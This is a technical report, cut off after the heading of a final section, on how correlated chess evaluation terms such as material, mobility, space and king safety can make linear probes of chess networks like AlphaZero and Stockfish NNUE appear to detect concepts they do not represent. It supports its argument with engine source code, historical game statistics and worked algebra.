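# Correlated chess concepts as a confound in linear probes of chess networks

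## What a concept probe measures in a chess network

A concept probe is a small statistical model that estimates a human idea about a chess position, such as how freely a side's pieces can move, from the numbers inside a neural network that plays chess. Researchers use probes to find out whether a network that learned the game without human theory represents the ideas human players rely on. They run the network on many thousands of positions, record its activations (the numbers one of its layers computes for each position), and fit a regression that predicts the idea from the activations. If the regression predicts well on positions outside its training set, they usually conclude that the layer represents the idea.

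That conclusion can be wrong even when the prediction is good. Material is the total value of the pieces a side has left, and mobility is roughly the number of squares those pieces attack. Extra pieces usually attack extra squares, so material and mobility tend to rise and fall together in real games. Suppose a layer encodes material but nothing about where the pieces can go, and that material and mobility correlate at 0.8 across the sampled positions (an invented figure). A regression from that layer to mobility will rely on material and explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance in mobility. A researcher who saw only the 64% might well report that the layer represents mobility. Material is a correlate of mobility here, meaning a quantity that varies with it across the sample. It is also a confound, meaning a correlate that lets a probe score well even though the layer does not represent the concept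 being probed.

### Chess ideas as numbers

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For a yes/no concept, the number is 1 or 0; the paper's example is whether the side to move still has both bishops. The function's value for a position is called the concept label for that position.

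Most of the labels come from Stockfish, a free and very strong chess engine. Its older versions judged positions with a handcrafted evaluation, a formula written by programmers that scores a position as it stands. Six terms of that formula come up again and again in probing studies:

- Material adds up the value of the pieces. The textbook values are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen; Stockfish's own values also shift with the stage of the game and the square a piece stands on.
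- Imbalance compares the two sides' mix of pieces and rewards certain combinations, most notably a pair of bishops.
- Mobility scores each piece by the number of squares it attacks, leaving out poor destinations such as squares that an enemy pawn guards.
- Space counts the safe squares a side has on the four central files, on its own second to fourth ranks.
- Threats scores attacks on vulnerable enemy pieces, for instance a piece that nothing defends, or a valuable piece that a pawn can attack by advancing.
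- King safety weighs the enemy pieces that bear on the squares around a king against the pawns that shelter it.

The source code of Stockfish 12, which Debian keeps in its archive, shows how such ideas become numbers. For mobility the programmers wrote a table. A knight with no squares available costs its side 62 points in the middlegame (in the engine's internal units), and a knight with eight squares earns 33; the mobility term is the sum of the table entries over a side's knights, bishops, rooks and queens. King safety is less tidy. The code adds up attackers, possible checks, weak squares and several other things into a single danger score, and for the middlegame it then squares that score, so two attackers can cost far more than twice as much as one. (The labels in the AlphaZero study came from Stockfish 8, an older version whose constants need not match these.)

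Each term has one value for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and the engine blends the two:

$$c = \varphi\, c_{mg} + (1-\varphi)\, c_{eg}$$

Here φ is the game phase, which the engine estimates from the pieces left on the board. It is 1 in a full middlegame and falls towards 0 as pieces come off. (The real code also scales down endgames that are hard to win.) The evaluation is the plain sum of the terms. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists thirteen terms for a later version, each with a weight of 1.

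What enters the sum is one side's score minus the other's. Chess programmers have worked this way from the start: Claude Shannon's formula of 1949, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* reproduces, takes 9 times the difference in queens, 5 times the difference in rooks, and so on down to 0.1 times the difference in mobility. A fragment of Stockfish's middlegame code on a University of Vermont page does the same thing by computing mobility for the position, computing it again with the colours swapped, and subtracting. So a researcher has two sorts of label to choose from. A one-sided term covers White alone or Black alone, while a difference term is

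$$c_{\text{difference}} = c_{\text{White}} - c_{\text{Black}}$$

The choice between a one-sided term and a difference term affects how well a probe can score without detecting the concept itself. If both sides have a mobility of 300 in a crowded middlegame and 40 in a bare endgame, the difference term is zero in both positions, but the one-sided term drops by 260. A probe could predict that drop from a layer that encodes only how full the board is.

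*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the engine Leela Chess Zero, sorts the Stockfish 8 terms into nine that have side-specific values (including mobility, space, threats and king safety) and four that have only an aggregate value (material, imbalance, pawn structure and the total). The nine terms each come in three versions (White, Black and difference), and the four aggregates come in one. Each version has a middlegame, an endgame and a blended value, which gives the 93 Stockfish labels in the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues. McGrath and colleagues concentrate on the blended difference terms because the engine's evaluation uses those. They also wrote 116 other labels, including a simple piece count for each side, which provides the one-sided material measure that Stockfish lacks.

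There is some evidence that the two forms behave differently under probing. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracts concept vectors, which are directions in activation space assigned to concepts, from AlphaZero and scores how well each vector satisfies its constraints. The one-sided mobility vectors score 1.0 at all four layers tested, while the difference versions score between 0.4 and 0.9.

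### The networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs an expected result and a probability for each move, and a search procedure uses both. The version that McGrath and colleagues probed has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, or 256 per square of the board. Leela Chess Zero is a similar, community-built engine with a large network that needs a graphics processor.

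Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network, in version 12. It runs fast enough on a CPU to score the huge number of positions that Stockfish's search visits. After the first hidden layer, the network has eight alternative stacks of layers and uses one of them depending on the number of pieces on the board, so game phase is built into the architecture. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore probed only the input and the first hidden layer.

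Recent chess transformers compute a separate vector of activations for each token in a sequence. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probes a network of this type. One version of the probe uses only the activations for the move token, and another uses those for the whole sequence.

### The probe and its score

Write **z** for the activations of one layer in one position. For a concept that takes a range of values, a linear probe predicts the label as

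$$\hat{c}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

and for a yes/no concept it passes the same sum through a squashing function to get a probability of "yes":

$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* to keep the prediction error small over the training positions. A regression with 16,384 weights can fit chance patterns in the sample, so researchers add a penalty for large weights. McGrath and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero; Pálsson and Björnsson penalise the sum of squares (ridge regression). The probe is deliberately weak because a powerful one could work out mobility from the locations of the pieces, and researchers would then learn little about the network from its success. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment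 through the Prism of Chess* does use a small neural network as one of its three probes, but reports the same overall trend with all three.

For concepts with a range of values the score is r², the share of the label's variance that the probe explains on test positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(c_m - \hat{c}_m\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(c_m - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

The sums run over the test positions, and c̄ is the average label. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always predicts the average gets 0. The denominator depends on the positions as well as the concept, so r² depends on both the probe and the sample. The AlphaZero study drew its positions from 100,000 games in a human database, whereas the NNUE study sampled 100,000 positions from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero generated. An r² of 0.6 for mobility would therefore not mean the same thing in both studies.

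Yes/no concepts need a different score, because many of them are rare. If a side can capture the enemy queen in 5% of positions (a made-up rate), a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by balancing the data, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions for training and for testing, and then rescaling:

$$s = 2a - 1$$

where *a* is the fraction of test positions the probe gets right. Guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1, so 90% right becomes 0.8. Balancing equalises the label and nothing else, though. Positions in which a side still has both bishops will tend to come from earlier in the game than positions in which it has lost one, and a balanced test set for the bishop pair would still reward a probe that had found only the number of pieces.

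Low scores are hard to interpret too. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe with a penalty that zeroes most weights can miss a concept the network spreads over many squares. The label may also capture the concept poorly. King safety is the clearest example. NNUE's activations correspond poorly to Stockfish's handcrafted king-safety term, but when Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions, they found that NNUE often evaluates attacks on the king more realistically than the handcrafted formula does. They concluded that NNUE evaluates king safety in some other way. The low r² is therefore at least as much evidence of a flaw in the formula as of one in the network. McGrath and colleagues also concede that no particular r² value marks the point at which a concept becomes present.

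### Three claims that one score can seem to support

People who read a probing result may take it to support any of three claims, and the evidence needed is different for each.

1. Predictability: a linear function of the layer's activations predicts the concept label on new positions drawn from the same source.
2. Separate representation: the layer holds the concept apart from its correlates. Among positions with equal material, equal space and equal king safety, some linear function of the activations still tracks mobility.
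3. Use: the network's evaluation or choice of move depends on what the layer holds about the concept.

A high r² on test positions establishes predictability, but doesn't by itself establish either of the other two. In the opening example, mobility can be predicted from the layer even though the layer has no separate representation of it. Correlated concepts can cause this, and most of what follows is about how to establish more than predictability.

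Every label is a function of the position, so any layer from which the board can be reconstructed "holds" mobility in a trivial sense, even if mobility is hard to extract. McGrath and colleagues discuss this and settle on a practical reading, in which a layer holds the information that a simple probe can extract from it. The separate-representation claim uses this reading and also requires the probe to find the part of mobility that material and the other concepts do not supply.

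The AlphaZero study bases its conclusions on the stated assumption that a layer represents a concept if the concept can be linearly predicted from it. It acknowledges as a limitation that a probe cannot distinguish a confounder from the concept itself. Testing on held-out positions does not solve this problem, because a confounder that correlates with the concept in the training games will correlate with it just as well in other games from the same database.

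The study's two control experiments do not rule out this confound either. One trains the probe on a random target, to check that the activations do not let a probe fit arbitrary targets. The other trains it on the network's raw input, to see how much the network's own computation adds. But if the network computes the difference in material and stores it compactly, a mobility probe on that layer could beat one on the raw input even if the layer does not represent mobility. This is plausible, because McGrath and colleagues found that their sparse probes could predict the simple difference in piece values only after the network was trained, and better in deeper layers. The controls were not designed to test whether this happened to their mobility scores.

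Testing whether the network uses a concept requires an intervention, which means changing something and observing what the network does. One option is to change the activations from which the probe reads the concept. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states that no real position produces, with incoherent results downstream. The other option is to change the position, but the rules of chess make it hard to change one concept alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen off the line to safety would switch off the label "the queen can be captured", but it would also expose the king, switching on the label "in check" and changing a range of other labels.

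## Why material, mobility, space and king safety vary together

Chess concepts are hard to separate because a single piece can affect several of them. A white knight on e5 adds 3 to White's material on the textbook scale. It attacks eight squares (c4, c6, d3, d7, f3, f7, g4 and g6), which add to White's mobility. Two of these, f7 and g6, are close to a black king on g8, so the knight also makes that king less safe. Removing the knight changes all three labels at once, and would also change White's threats score if a black rook stood on d7.

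Some of the correlation between concepts therefore comes from the formulas, which count the same pieces several times. Some comes from conditions that affect every term, such as how many pieces are left and which side is ahead. Players also create correlation by turning one kind of advantage into another during the game.

### Terms that count the same pieces

The source code of *pleco_engine 0.1.6*, a small Rust engine on Docs.rs, shows how the sharing works. Its evaluation has much the same terms as Stockfish's and appears to be a translation of Stockfish's code from around versions 8 and 9, so it is a reasonable guide to the labels in the AlphaZero study, although individual constants may differ.

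Losing a piece usually lowers a side's mobility score, but the remaining pieces recover some of the loss. The engine's table gives a knight with eight usable squares 36 points in the middlegame. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on e5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8, a knight on a6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Black's pawns guard g6, so White's knight has seven usable squares, worth 29 points. The rook has nine, also worth 29. If the knight is removed, the rook gains e7 and e8, and its eleven squares are worth 38. White's middlegame mobility therefore falls from 58 to 38, a drop of 20 points rather than the knight's full 29. On the endgame scale, which gives rooks large bonuses for open lines, it falls by only 6, from 171 to 165.

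King danger depends on material more abruptly. The code defines a ring around each king; for a king on g8, this is f8, h8 and the f, g and h squares on the seventh and sixth ranks. It counts attacks on the ring only while the opponent's pieces, excluding pawns, are worth at least a rook and a knight. In the position above, White has exactly that much, so losing the knight removes an attacker and also stops the code from counting any later attack by the rook.

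The enemy queen matters for a similar reason. Docs.rs lists an attack weight of 78 for a knight, 56 for a bishop, 45 for a rook and only 11 for a queen, but a safe queen check adds 780 to the danger score. Exchanging queens removes both contributions, along with 9 points of material from each side and the queens' attacks on other squares.

Chessprogramming wiki's *King Safety* describes a simple scheme in which attackers multiply each other's effect, as they do in Stockfish's squared danger score. The engine adds up the value of the attacks near the king and scales the sum by the number of attackers. One attacker scores nothing, two score 50% of the sum, three 75% and four 88%. If the knight on e5 attacks alone, removing it doesn't change the score. If a queen is also attacking, removing the knight takes the score from half the combined value to zero. A researcher therefore can't remove the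 influence of material on king safety by subtracting a fixed amount per piece.

Stockfish's space score depends partly on how many pieces a side has. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the engine multiplies the number of safe central squares by a weight that depends on the side's piece count minus the number of open files (files without pawns). If the weight were exactly that difference, a side with ten safe squares, thirteen pieces and two open files would have a space score of 10 × 11 = 110. Losing a knight would lower the score to 100, even if the side still controlled the same ten squares.

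Stockfish's developers added open files to the formula in September 2016, shortly before Stockfish 8 came out in November. The reason given in the commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20160902-2204* (2016), is that an open file often helps a cramped player exchange pieces, so a space advantage is worth less when there is one. The space label therefore carries information about piece count and pawn structure, and a layer that represents both already contains part of the information needed to predict space.

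The overlap also works in the other direction, because the Rust engine's material values, like Stockfish's, depend on the square a piece stands on. Programmers generally value a knight more in the centre than in a corner. A knight in the corner can move to at most two squares and scores −9 for mobility, while one in the centre can score up to 36. Moving a knight from a1 to e5 can therefore raise both the material and mobility labels without changing the number of pieces. Researchers who want to hold material constant have to decide whether they mean the piece count or the engine's label.

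In the same code, when material, placement and pawn structure put one side more than 1,500 internal units ahead, the engine returns its evaluation early, without calculating mobility, king safety, threats or space, and its printed table shows zeros for them. A dataset that automatically collected those zeros as labels would contain an artificial link between large leads and zero mobility. It is worth checking Stockfish 8's source for the same shortcut before using its labels for lopsided positions.

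### Game phase and material leads

As pieces are exchanged, most evaluation terms calculated for one side shrink together. White has fewer pieces, which together attack fewer squares, and fewer of them can join an attack on the black king. The Rust code also has a "space threshold" of 12,222 units, apparently the total piece value below which it stops scoring space. These terms can therefore correlate across stages of the game even if White's mobility and space are unrelated at any given stage.

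Stockfish's blending of middlegame and endgame values strengthens the effect. Until May 2017, its king-danger score was "a pure midgame term", according to a commit message on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119* (2017). Stockfish 8 predates that change, so its blended king danger is the middlegame score multiplied by the game phase φ. According to the message, the engine could not properly evaluate a neutral exchange on one wing while it had an attack on the other. The exchange lowered φ, which reduced the value of the attack even though the attack had not changed.

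A little algebra shows how much correlation a shared multiplier can produce. Let *a* and *b* be two middlegame scores, and suppose that *a*, *b* and φ vary independently of one another. The covariance of the blended scores is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\varphi a,\varphi b)=\bar a\,\bar b\,\operatorname{Var}(\varphi)$$

where the bars denote averages. If *a* and *b* each average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and φ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the blended scores correlate at 0.74. (The inputs are invented.) Using the unblended middlegame values removes this multiplier, but not the more basic fact that fewer pieces attack fewer squares.

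Difference terms largely avoid the problem. White's advantages in mobility and king safety both average close to zero over a large set of games, so the product on the right is nearly zero. Phase still affects how large the differences can get, but it doesn't determine which side they favour.

The difference terms vary together because a lead for one side tends to shift them in the same direction. If White is a rook up, White tends to attack more squares, have more pieces available to attack the king and create more threats than Black. If Black is a rook up, the signs are reversed. Across both kinds of position, the differences in material, mobility and king safety therefore correlate positively. The signs need some care with one-sided labels, because more material for White tends to go with lower safety for the black king.

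Hartmann (1987), in the first part of *How to Extract Relevant Knowledge from Grandmaster Games*, collected data that bear on this. He computed ten evaluation notions in 62,965 positions from grandmaster games and reported the average of each for the eventual winners and losers. These averages aren't correlations, but they determine part of one. Write *x* and *y* for the White-minus-Black differences in two notions, and suppose that each colour wins half the games and that the winner leads by μ<sub>x</sub> and μ<sub>y</sub> on average, whichever colour it is. Then

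$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)=\mu_x\,\mu_y+\text{(average covariance among games with the same winner)}$$

Mixing games that White won with games that Black won increases the covariance between any two concepts in which winners tend to be ahead.

Hartmann cautioned that his method shows whether a notion is relevant but does not reliably show its relative importance. One likely reason is that the notions overlap. The Chess Programming Wiki similarly warns engine programmers that features should be independent when they tune the weights, and that hidden dependencies make an evaluation function hard to maintain.

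### Players convert one advantage into another

Even if the formulas shared nothing, the concepts would still be linked in games between good players, because each position depends on what happened many moves earlier. For example, a player with more active pieces may win a pawn by attacking something the opponent cannot defend in time. A player who is a pawn up may then exchange pieces, which changes the mobility of both sides.

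Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, followed this process in master games from 1914 to 1933, measuring mobility as the number of legal moves. In 78 games that ended decisively by move 40, average mobility rose while the players developed their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The winners had more moves than the losers throughout, and their margin kept growing. The rise and fall is the phase effect again. We would expect the growing margin if stronger positions help players gain further advantages, but it could also come from a widening material lead.

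Slater also described a combination as an exchange of one kind of advantage for another, as when a player sacrifices material to open a file towards the opposing king. Just after a sound sacrifice, the player is behind in material but has a strong attack, so such positions lower the correlation between the two differences.

*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, by MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, records an early dispute, at the same symposium, over which advantage comes first. Alan Turing accepted that mobility is a useful measure of who is better in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He compared this to studying the laundry of men in various positions and concluding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a lot of shirts to the wash. Slater took this to mean that strategic advantage causes mobility. He disagreed,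 saying that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other strategic advantage can be detected.

Slater's point about timing is some evidence for his view, but a hidden advantage could also produce a visible lead in mobility first and in something else later. Which explanation is right makes no difference to a probe trained on a fixed set of games, because the data contain the same association either way. It matters when researchers alter a position and want to know which other concepts should change with it.

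The discussion also suggests that the link varies with style. F. L. Stumpers pointed out that players of the 1920s had adopted openings that gave less weight to mobility, such as Alekhine's Defence, in which a knight moves around the board without increasing its side's mobility. Slater conceded that chess has fashions. A correlation measured in his games may not hold for games played a century later or by an engine.

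### What researchers have measured

Slater also reported the clearest published figure, a correlation of +0.83 between mobility and control of space, and concluded that the two concepts are "nearly identical". Squaring the correlation gives 0.69, so either concept would predict about 69% of the other's variance. This is their overlap, meaning the share of a concept's variance that other concepts predict linearly in a given set of positions. The remaining 31% is the unique variance, and adding material, phase and king safety as predictors can only reduce it.

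A correlation of 0.83 leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, so "nearly identical" is too strong. The figure also may not hold for Stockfish labels. Slater counted the squares in the opponent's half that a player could deny to the opponent for at least a move, whereas Stockfish counts safe central squares in a player's own territory. Slater's measure is close to mobility almost by definition, because pieces that attack many squares can deny many squares. He also doesn't say how many positions he used, or whether he correlated one side's totals or the differences between the sides.

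Differences in how researchers count mobility probably matter less. In the second part of his study, Hartmann reports a high correlation among four measures in 60,177 grandmaster positions: legal moves, pseudo-legal moves (which ignore whether the mover's own king is left in check), squares attacked and distinct squares attacked. Stockfish also excludes poor squares and applies a scoring table, so its mobility label may be somewhat further from a plain count.

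For material and mobility, Slater gives only indirect evidence. One side had won material by move 20 in just 98 of 350 games, which leaves material level in 72% of them. In 380 games that reached move 20 with material level, mobility still went with the result. Slater fitted the line

$$f = 0.086 + 1.658\,M$$

where *f* is White's wins minus Black's wins as a fraction of all games, and *M* is White's lead in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1. A lead of about 0.11 corresponds to *f* = 0.27, the same value Slater found for White being a pawn up at that stage. Mobility therefore varies, and matters, when the piece count is equal. A probe for mobility has something distinct to find, at least in master games around move 20.

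Slater's prediction errors support the same conclusion. He counted errors in points, and random guessing gives an error of 89 points per hundred games. (This matches a rule of one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking a win for a loss, if wins, draws and losses are equally common.) Ranking games by mobility reduced the error to 63, and adding material advantage reduced it to 55, which suggests that the two measures are not interchangeable.

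This report has no full correlation matrix of the Stockfish terms, either for the human games in the AlphaZero study or for any other set of positions, and no figures from 2025 or 2026. Such a matrix would take little computation, since it needs only the labels and no neural network. Without one, the overlap between the concepts in a given probing study is unknown.

### Why the figures depend on the choice of games

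A correlation matrix computed on one collection of games may not hold for another. McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of human games partly for this reason. AlphaZero's style changes during training, so using positions from its own games would have changed the distribution of both concepts and activations from one checkpoint to the next.

The rules for ending self-play games also affect these correlations. In AlphaZero's training, 80% of games ended early once one side's expected score fell to 5% or less, and the other 20% were played to the end. Early resignation removes many positions in which one side is far ahead, where a material lead is accompanied by differences in the other concepts. As an invented example, if material and mobility differences correlate linearly at 0.8 in games played to the end, and resignation halves the spread of the material difference but changes nothing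 else, the correlation drops to 0.55. Human masters also resign, while weaker players often continue in hopeless positions, so the strength of the players in a database should have a similar effect.

In self-play, AlphaZero chooses each of its first thirty half-moves at random, with probability proportional to how much the search favoured it, and noise in the search makes unusual moves more likely. Unusual openings may produce combinations of material, space and king safety that masters avoid. This could weaken correlations that come from players' habits, but not those built into the formulas for the concepts.

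Puzzles probably differ most, because they are composed or selected to contain a forced win or another decisive tactic. Many of them will therefore have high levels of threats and king danger. Selection can also create a correlation that wasn't there before. Suppose that material and attacking chances are unrelated in ordinary games, and that a collector keeps only positions where White is winning. If White is behind in material in one of these positions, White must have a strong attack. Across the collection, more material now goes with less attack. A probe trained on positions where the two rise together would then tend to overestimate White's attack when White is ahead in material and underestimate it when White is behind.

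## How a probe can succeed by reading a correlate: theory and controlled tests

### A layer that holds only material

Consider again a layer that encodes material exactly and nothing else that bears on mobility. Express both concepts in standard deviations from their averages, call them *m* and *c*, and let them correlate at ρ = 0.6 across the sampled positions (an invented figure). Mobility then splits into a part that follows material and a remainder *u* that doesn't correlate with it:

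$$c = \rho\, m + u, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(u) = 1-\rho^2$$

Nothing in the layer correlates with *u*, so the best linear probe predicts ρ*m*. Its errors have a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The label's variance is 1, so the score is r² = 0.36. If the layer encodes only several correlates of mobility, the same argument gives a score equal to the share of mobility's variance that they linearly explain together.

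Testing on new positions from the same source won't expose the mistake, because the probe will score about 0.36 on those too. A larger test set would only measure that score more precisely.

Positions from a different source may expose it. If material and mobility correlate at ρ′ there, with the same averages and spreads as before, the old probe scores

$$r^2 = 2\rho\rho' - \rho^2$$

The probe's score on the new positions is −0.36 if the two concepts are unrelated there, 0 if they correlate at 0.3, and 0.60 if they correlate at 0.8. So the score can go up on a new database even if the layer doesn't represent mobility. A researcher who tests a probe on a second source needs to know how strongly the concepts correlate in both sources.

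A low score for a concept is also evidence about its correlate. If a layer encodes material exactly, a mobility probe can score at least 0.36 on it. If a well-fitted probe scores only 0.10, the layer has no good linear encoding of mobility, and its encoding of material must be incomplete. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues more generally that if every attempted probe fails, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that neither the concept nor its correlate is there, and that a success still shows that the activations carry correlational information about the concept.

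### Tests in which the concept was absent

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, deliberately created this situation in networks that process text. For one test, they made up 1,000 short texts, each containing either ten number words ("seven", "thirty") or ten other words, and the network had to tell the two kinds apart. They probed for length, which they varied by adding the word "pad" ten times to some texts. A second test used 10,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a standard dataset. The network had to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the probed concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never".

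To get a network without the concept, they trained it only on examples with the same concept label. In the second test, for instance, none of the training sentences contained a negation word, so negation could not help with the task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the concept from the network's representation. The probing datasets differed in κ, the fraction of examples in which the task label and the concept label agreed.

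At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose with κ, although the concept was absent throughout. In related experiments in the same paper, accuracy was roughly proportional to κ, as expected of a probe that has found only the task label, since it is right whenever the labels agree. If each label is "yes" half the time, agreement in 80% of examples gives a correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. This is a yes/no version of the material and mobility example, and the probe would be right 80% of the time.

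Kumar and colleagues also probed a representation that did contain the concept. The probe's accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and higher at larger values of κ, so a correlate can inflate a probe's score even when the concept is present.

The second network may still have represented the concept, because it started from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a lot of ordinary text. In the paper's removal experiments, the probes for such networks saw the data only once. If that was also true here, the 50% may partly reflect a weak probe. The rise with κ is harder to explain this way, because the concept became easier to predict only when the task label became a better guide to it.

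Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (*ICON decomposition*, 2026) found a similar pattern in image networks. They generated images from a causal graph they had specified, so they could work out how much each of 100 concepts influenced a network's activations. Of these concepts, 85 had no influence. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant concepts and influential ones from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The factor is large partly because the starting values were small. They compare the error to omitted-variable bias, in which a regression that leaves out a predictor attributes its effect to a correlated predictor that stays in.

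They also tested a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a certain artifact, the outline of a microscope lens. They inserted the artifact into the images used for probing, so that its correlation with melanoma went from 0.30 to 0.94. In the network's last two layers, the artifact's share of the probe's total importance should have been zero but reached as much as 12%. Early layers did encode the lens outline, which was visible in the images, so detecting it there would not have been a mistake.

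### What a score above the overlap guarantees

A probe's score can still establish something if the researcher also knows the overlap. Call the overlap *R*, and measure it on the same positions as the probe's score r². Now imagine a larger regression that predicts mobility from the layer's activations and the other concept labels together, and let *T* be the share of variance it explains. It can't do worse than the probe, because it could give the other labels a weight of zero, so *T* ≥ r². The other labels explain *R* by themselves and leave the unique variance, 1 − *R*. If the activations explain a share *q* of what is left, then

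$$T = R + q\,(1-R)$$

and therefore

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{r^2 - R}{1 - R}$$

With a score of 0.75 and an overlap of 0.50, the layer must explain at least half of mobility's unique variance. The formula gives zero or a negative number when the score is at or below the overlap, so the layer may then explain none of that variance.

The share *q* puts a number on the separate-representation claim. It says how well the activations track mobility once the other concepts are held fixed by linear regression (a standard theorem, which partialling out relies on, makes this precise). Some values of the lower bound:

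| Probe score r² | Overlap 0.36 | Overlap 0.50 | Overlap 0.70 | Overlap 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | none | none | none |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.17 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The 0.70 column is close to the overlap between mobility and control of space that Slater's correlation implies. At that overlap, many readers would take a score of 0.75 as a clear detection, but it would guarantee that the probe captures only a sixth of the unique variance.

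The true share can be far above the bound. If the overlap is 0.50 and a layer encodes the unique part of mobility exactly but none of the other concepts, the probe can explain only that unique half and scores 0.50. The bound is then zero, even though the layer explains all of the unique variance. A bound of zero is therefore a reason to run a sharper test, not evidence that the concept is missing.

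*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for signs that a language model saw a benchmark during training. It requires a similar comparison, between the probe and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. The equivalent for chess is the overlap, which is the score of the best linear predictor given the other concept labels but no access to the network.

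The guarantee has three limits, the most serious of which is probably that *R* covers only the concepts a researcher thought to include. Suppose material, space and king safety overlap with mobility at 0.50, and adding game phase raises this to 0.65 (invented figures). The bound for a score of 0.75 then falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

A long list may still fall short. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) simulates a population whose features all correlate equally although none causes another. An investigator removes one, two, four or eight of them by regression and then measures the association between two of the rest. For a linear version of this set-up, if every pair correlates at 0.6, the correlation that remains after removing *n* other features is

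$$\frac{0.6}{1 + 0.6\,n}$$

or 0.38 after one and still 0.10 after eight. Chess concepts could behave like this if many of them partly reflect which side is winning. AlphaZero's network has to estimate the expected result, so a layer that encoded only that estimate might explain some of mobility's unique variance. The expected result therefore belongs on the list.

The bound also fails to account for nonlinear combinations of the predictors. Suppose a middlegame score *a* is normally distributed around zero, and the game phase φ is independent of it and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The blended label φ*a* depends only on these two quantities, but a linear regression on them explains only 75% of its variance. If a layer holds the product, the probe scores 1, and the remaining 25% is all counted as "unique" to the layer. Adding squares and products to the predictors fixes this problem,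 and the derivation still holds.

A layer's nonlinear functions can also let a linear probe recover a concept from an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden quantities through 256 random cosine functions and then through an untrained network. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both quantities with an r² near 1. Training changed that score little but greatly raised the reverse score, the share of the activations' variance that the two quantities explain, which was about 0.2 in wide untrained networks and 0.99 in one trained with a penalty on large weights. A chess position is much more complicated than two numbers, so we can't conclude from the simulation that a probe could recover mobility from an untrained AlphaZero. Researchers can check this by computing the bound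 for the untrained network as well.

Both r² and *R* are estimates, and dividing by 1 − *R* magnifies their errors. With an overlap of 0.90, a score of 0.93 gives a bound of 0.30, while a score of 0.91 gives only 0.10. A poorly fitted probe lowers r² and makes the bound more conservative, but a poorly fitted overlap regression lowers *R* and makes the bound too high. Labels are quick to compute, so there is no good reason to estimate the overlap from a small sample. Positions from the same game resemble each other, so any error margin should come from resampling whole games.

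### Training on the clearest cases makes it worse

A researcher who wants a clean direction for high mobility might train a probe on the positions with the most and least mobility, leaving out the doubtful cases in between. But this selection makes a correlate look much more like the concept.

Take normally distributed values that correlate at 0.6, and a probe that has access only to material. It answers "high mobility" whenever material is above average. If the task is to say which half of the positions a position belongs to, its accuracy is

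$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin 0.6}{\pi} \approx 0.70$$

To calculate the result for the extremes, we can write material as 0.6*c* + 0.8*e*, where *c* is mobility and *e* is independent noise with a variance of 1. Material is then above average with probability Φ(0.75*c*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top 5% of positions have a mobility at least 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.06 on average. Averaged over that group, the probability is about 93%. By symmetry, material is below average in about 93% of the bottom 5%.

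| Positions compared | Accuracy when reading only the correlate | Rescaled score *s* = 2*a* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half against lower half | 70% | 0.41 |
| Top 25% against bottom 25% | 81% | 0.63 |
| Top 5% against bottom 5% | 93% | 0.87 |

A probe that measured mobility perfectly would score 100% in every row. The false detection scores 30 percentage points below the real one on the median split, but only 7 points below it on the extremes. Imperfect training could easily produce a 7-point gap.

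Keeping only the two extreme groups also raises the correlation between material and mobility from 0.6 to 0.84, and the overlap from 0.36 to 0.71. A researcher who compared a score from extreme positions with an overlap from ordinary ones would greatly overestimate what the score shows. This matters for concept vectors, such as those extracted from Leela Chess Zero, whenever they come from contrasting high-scoring positions with low-scoring ones. Evaluating the trained probe on unselected positions helps, because the accuracy of the material-only probe then drops back to 70%.

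### When the layer holds both concepts

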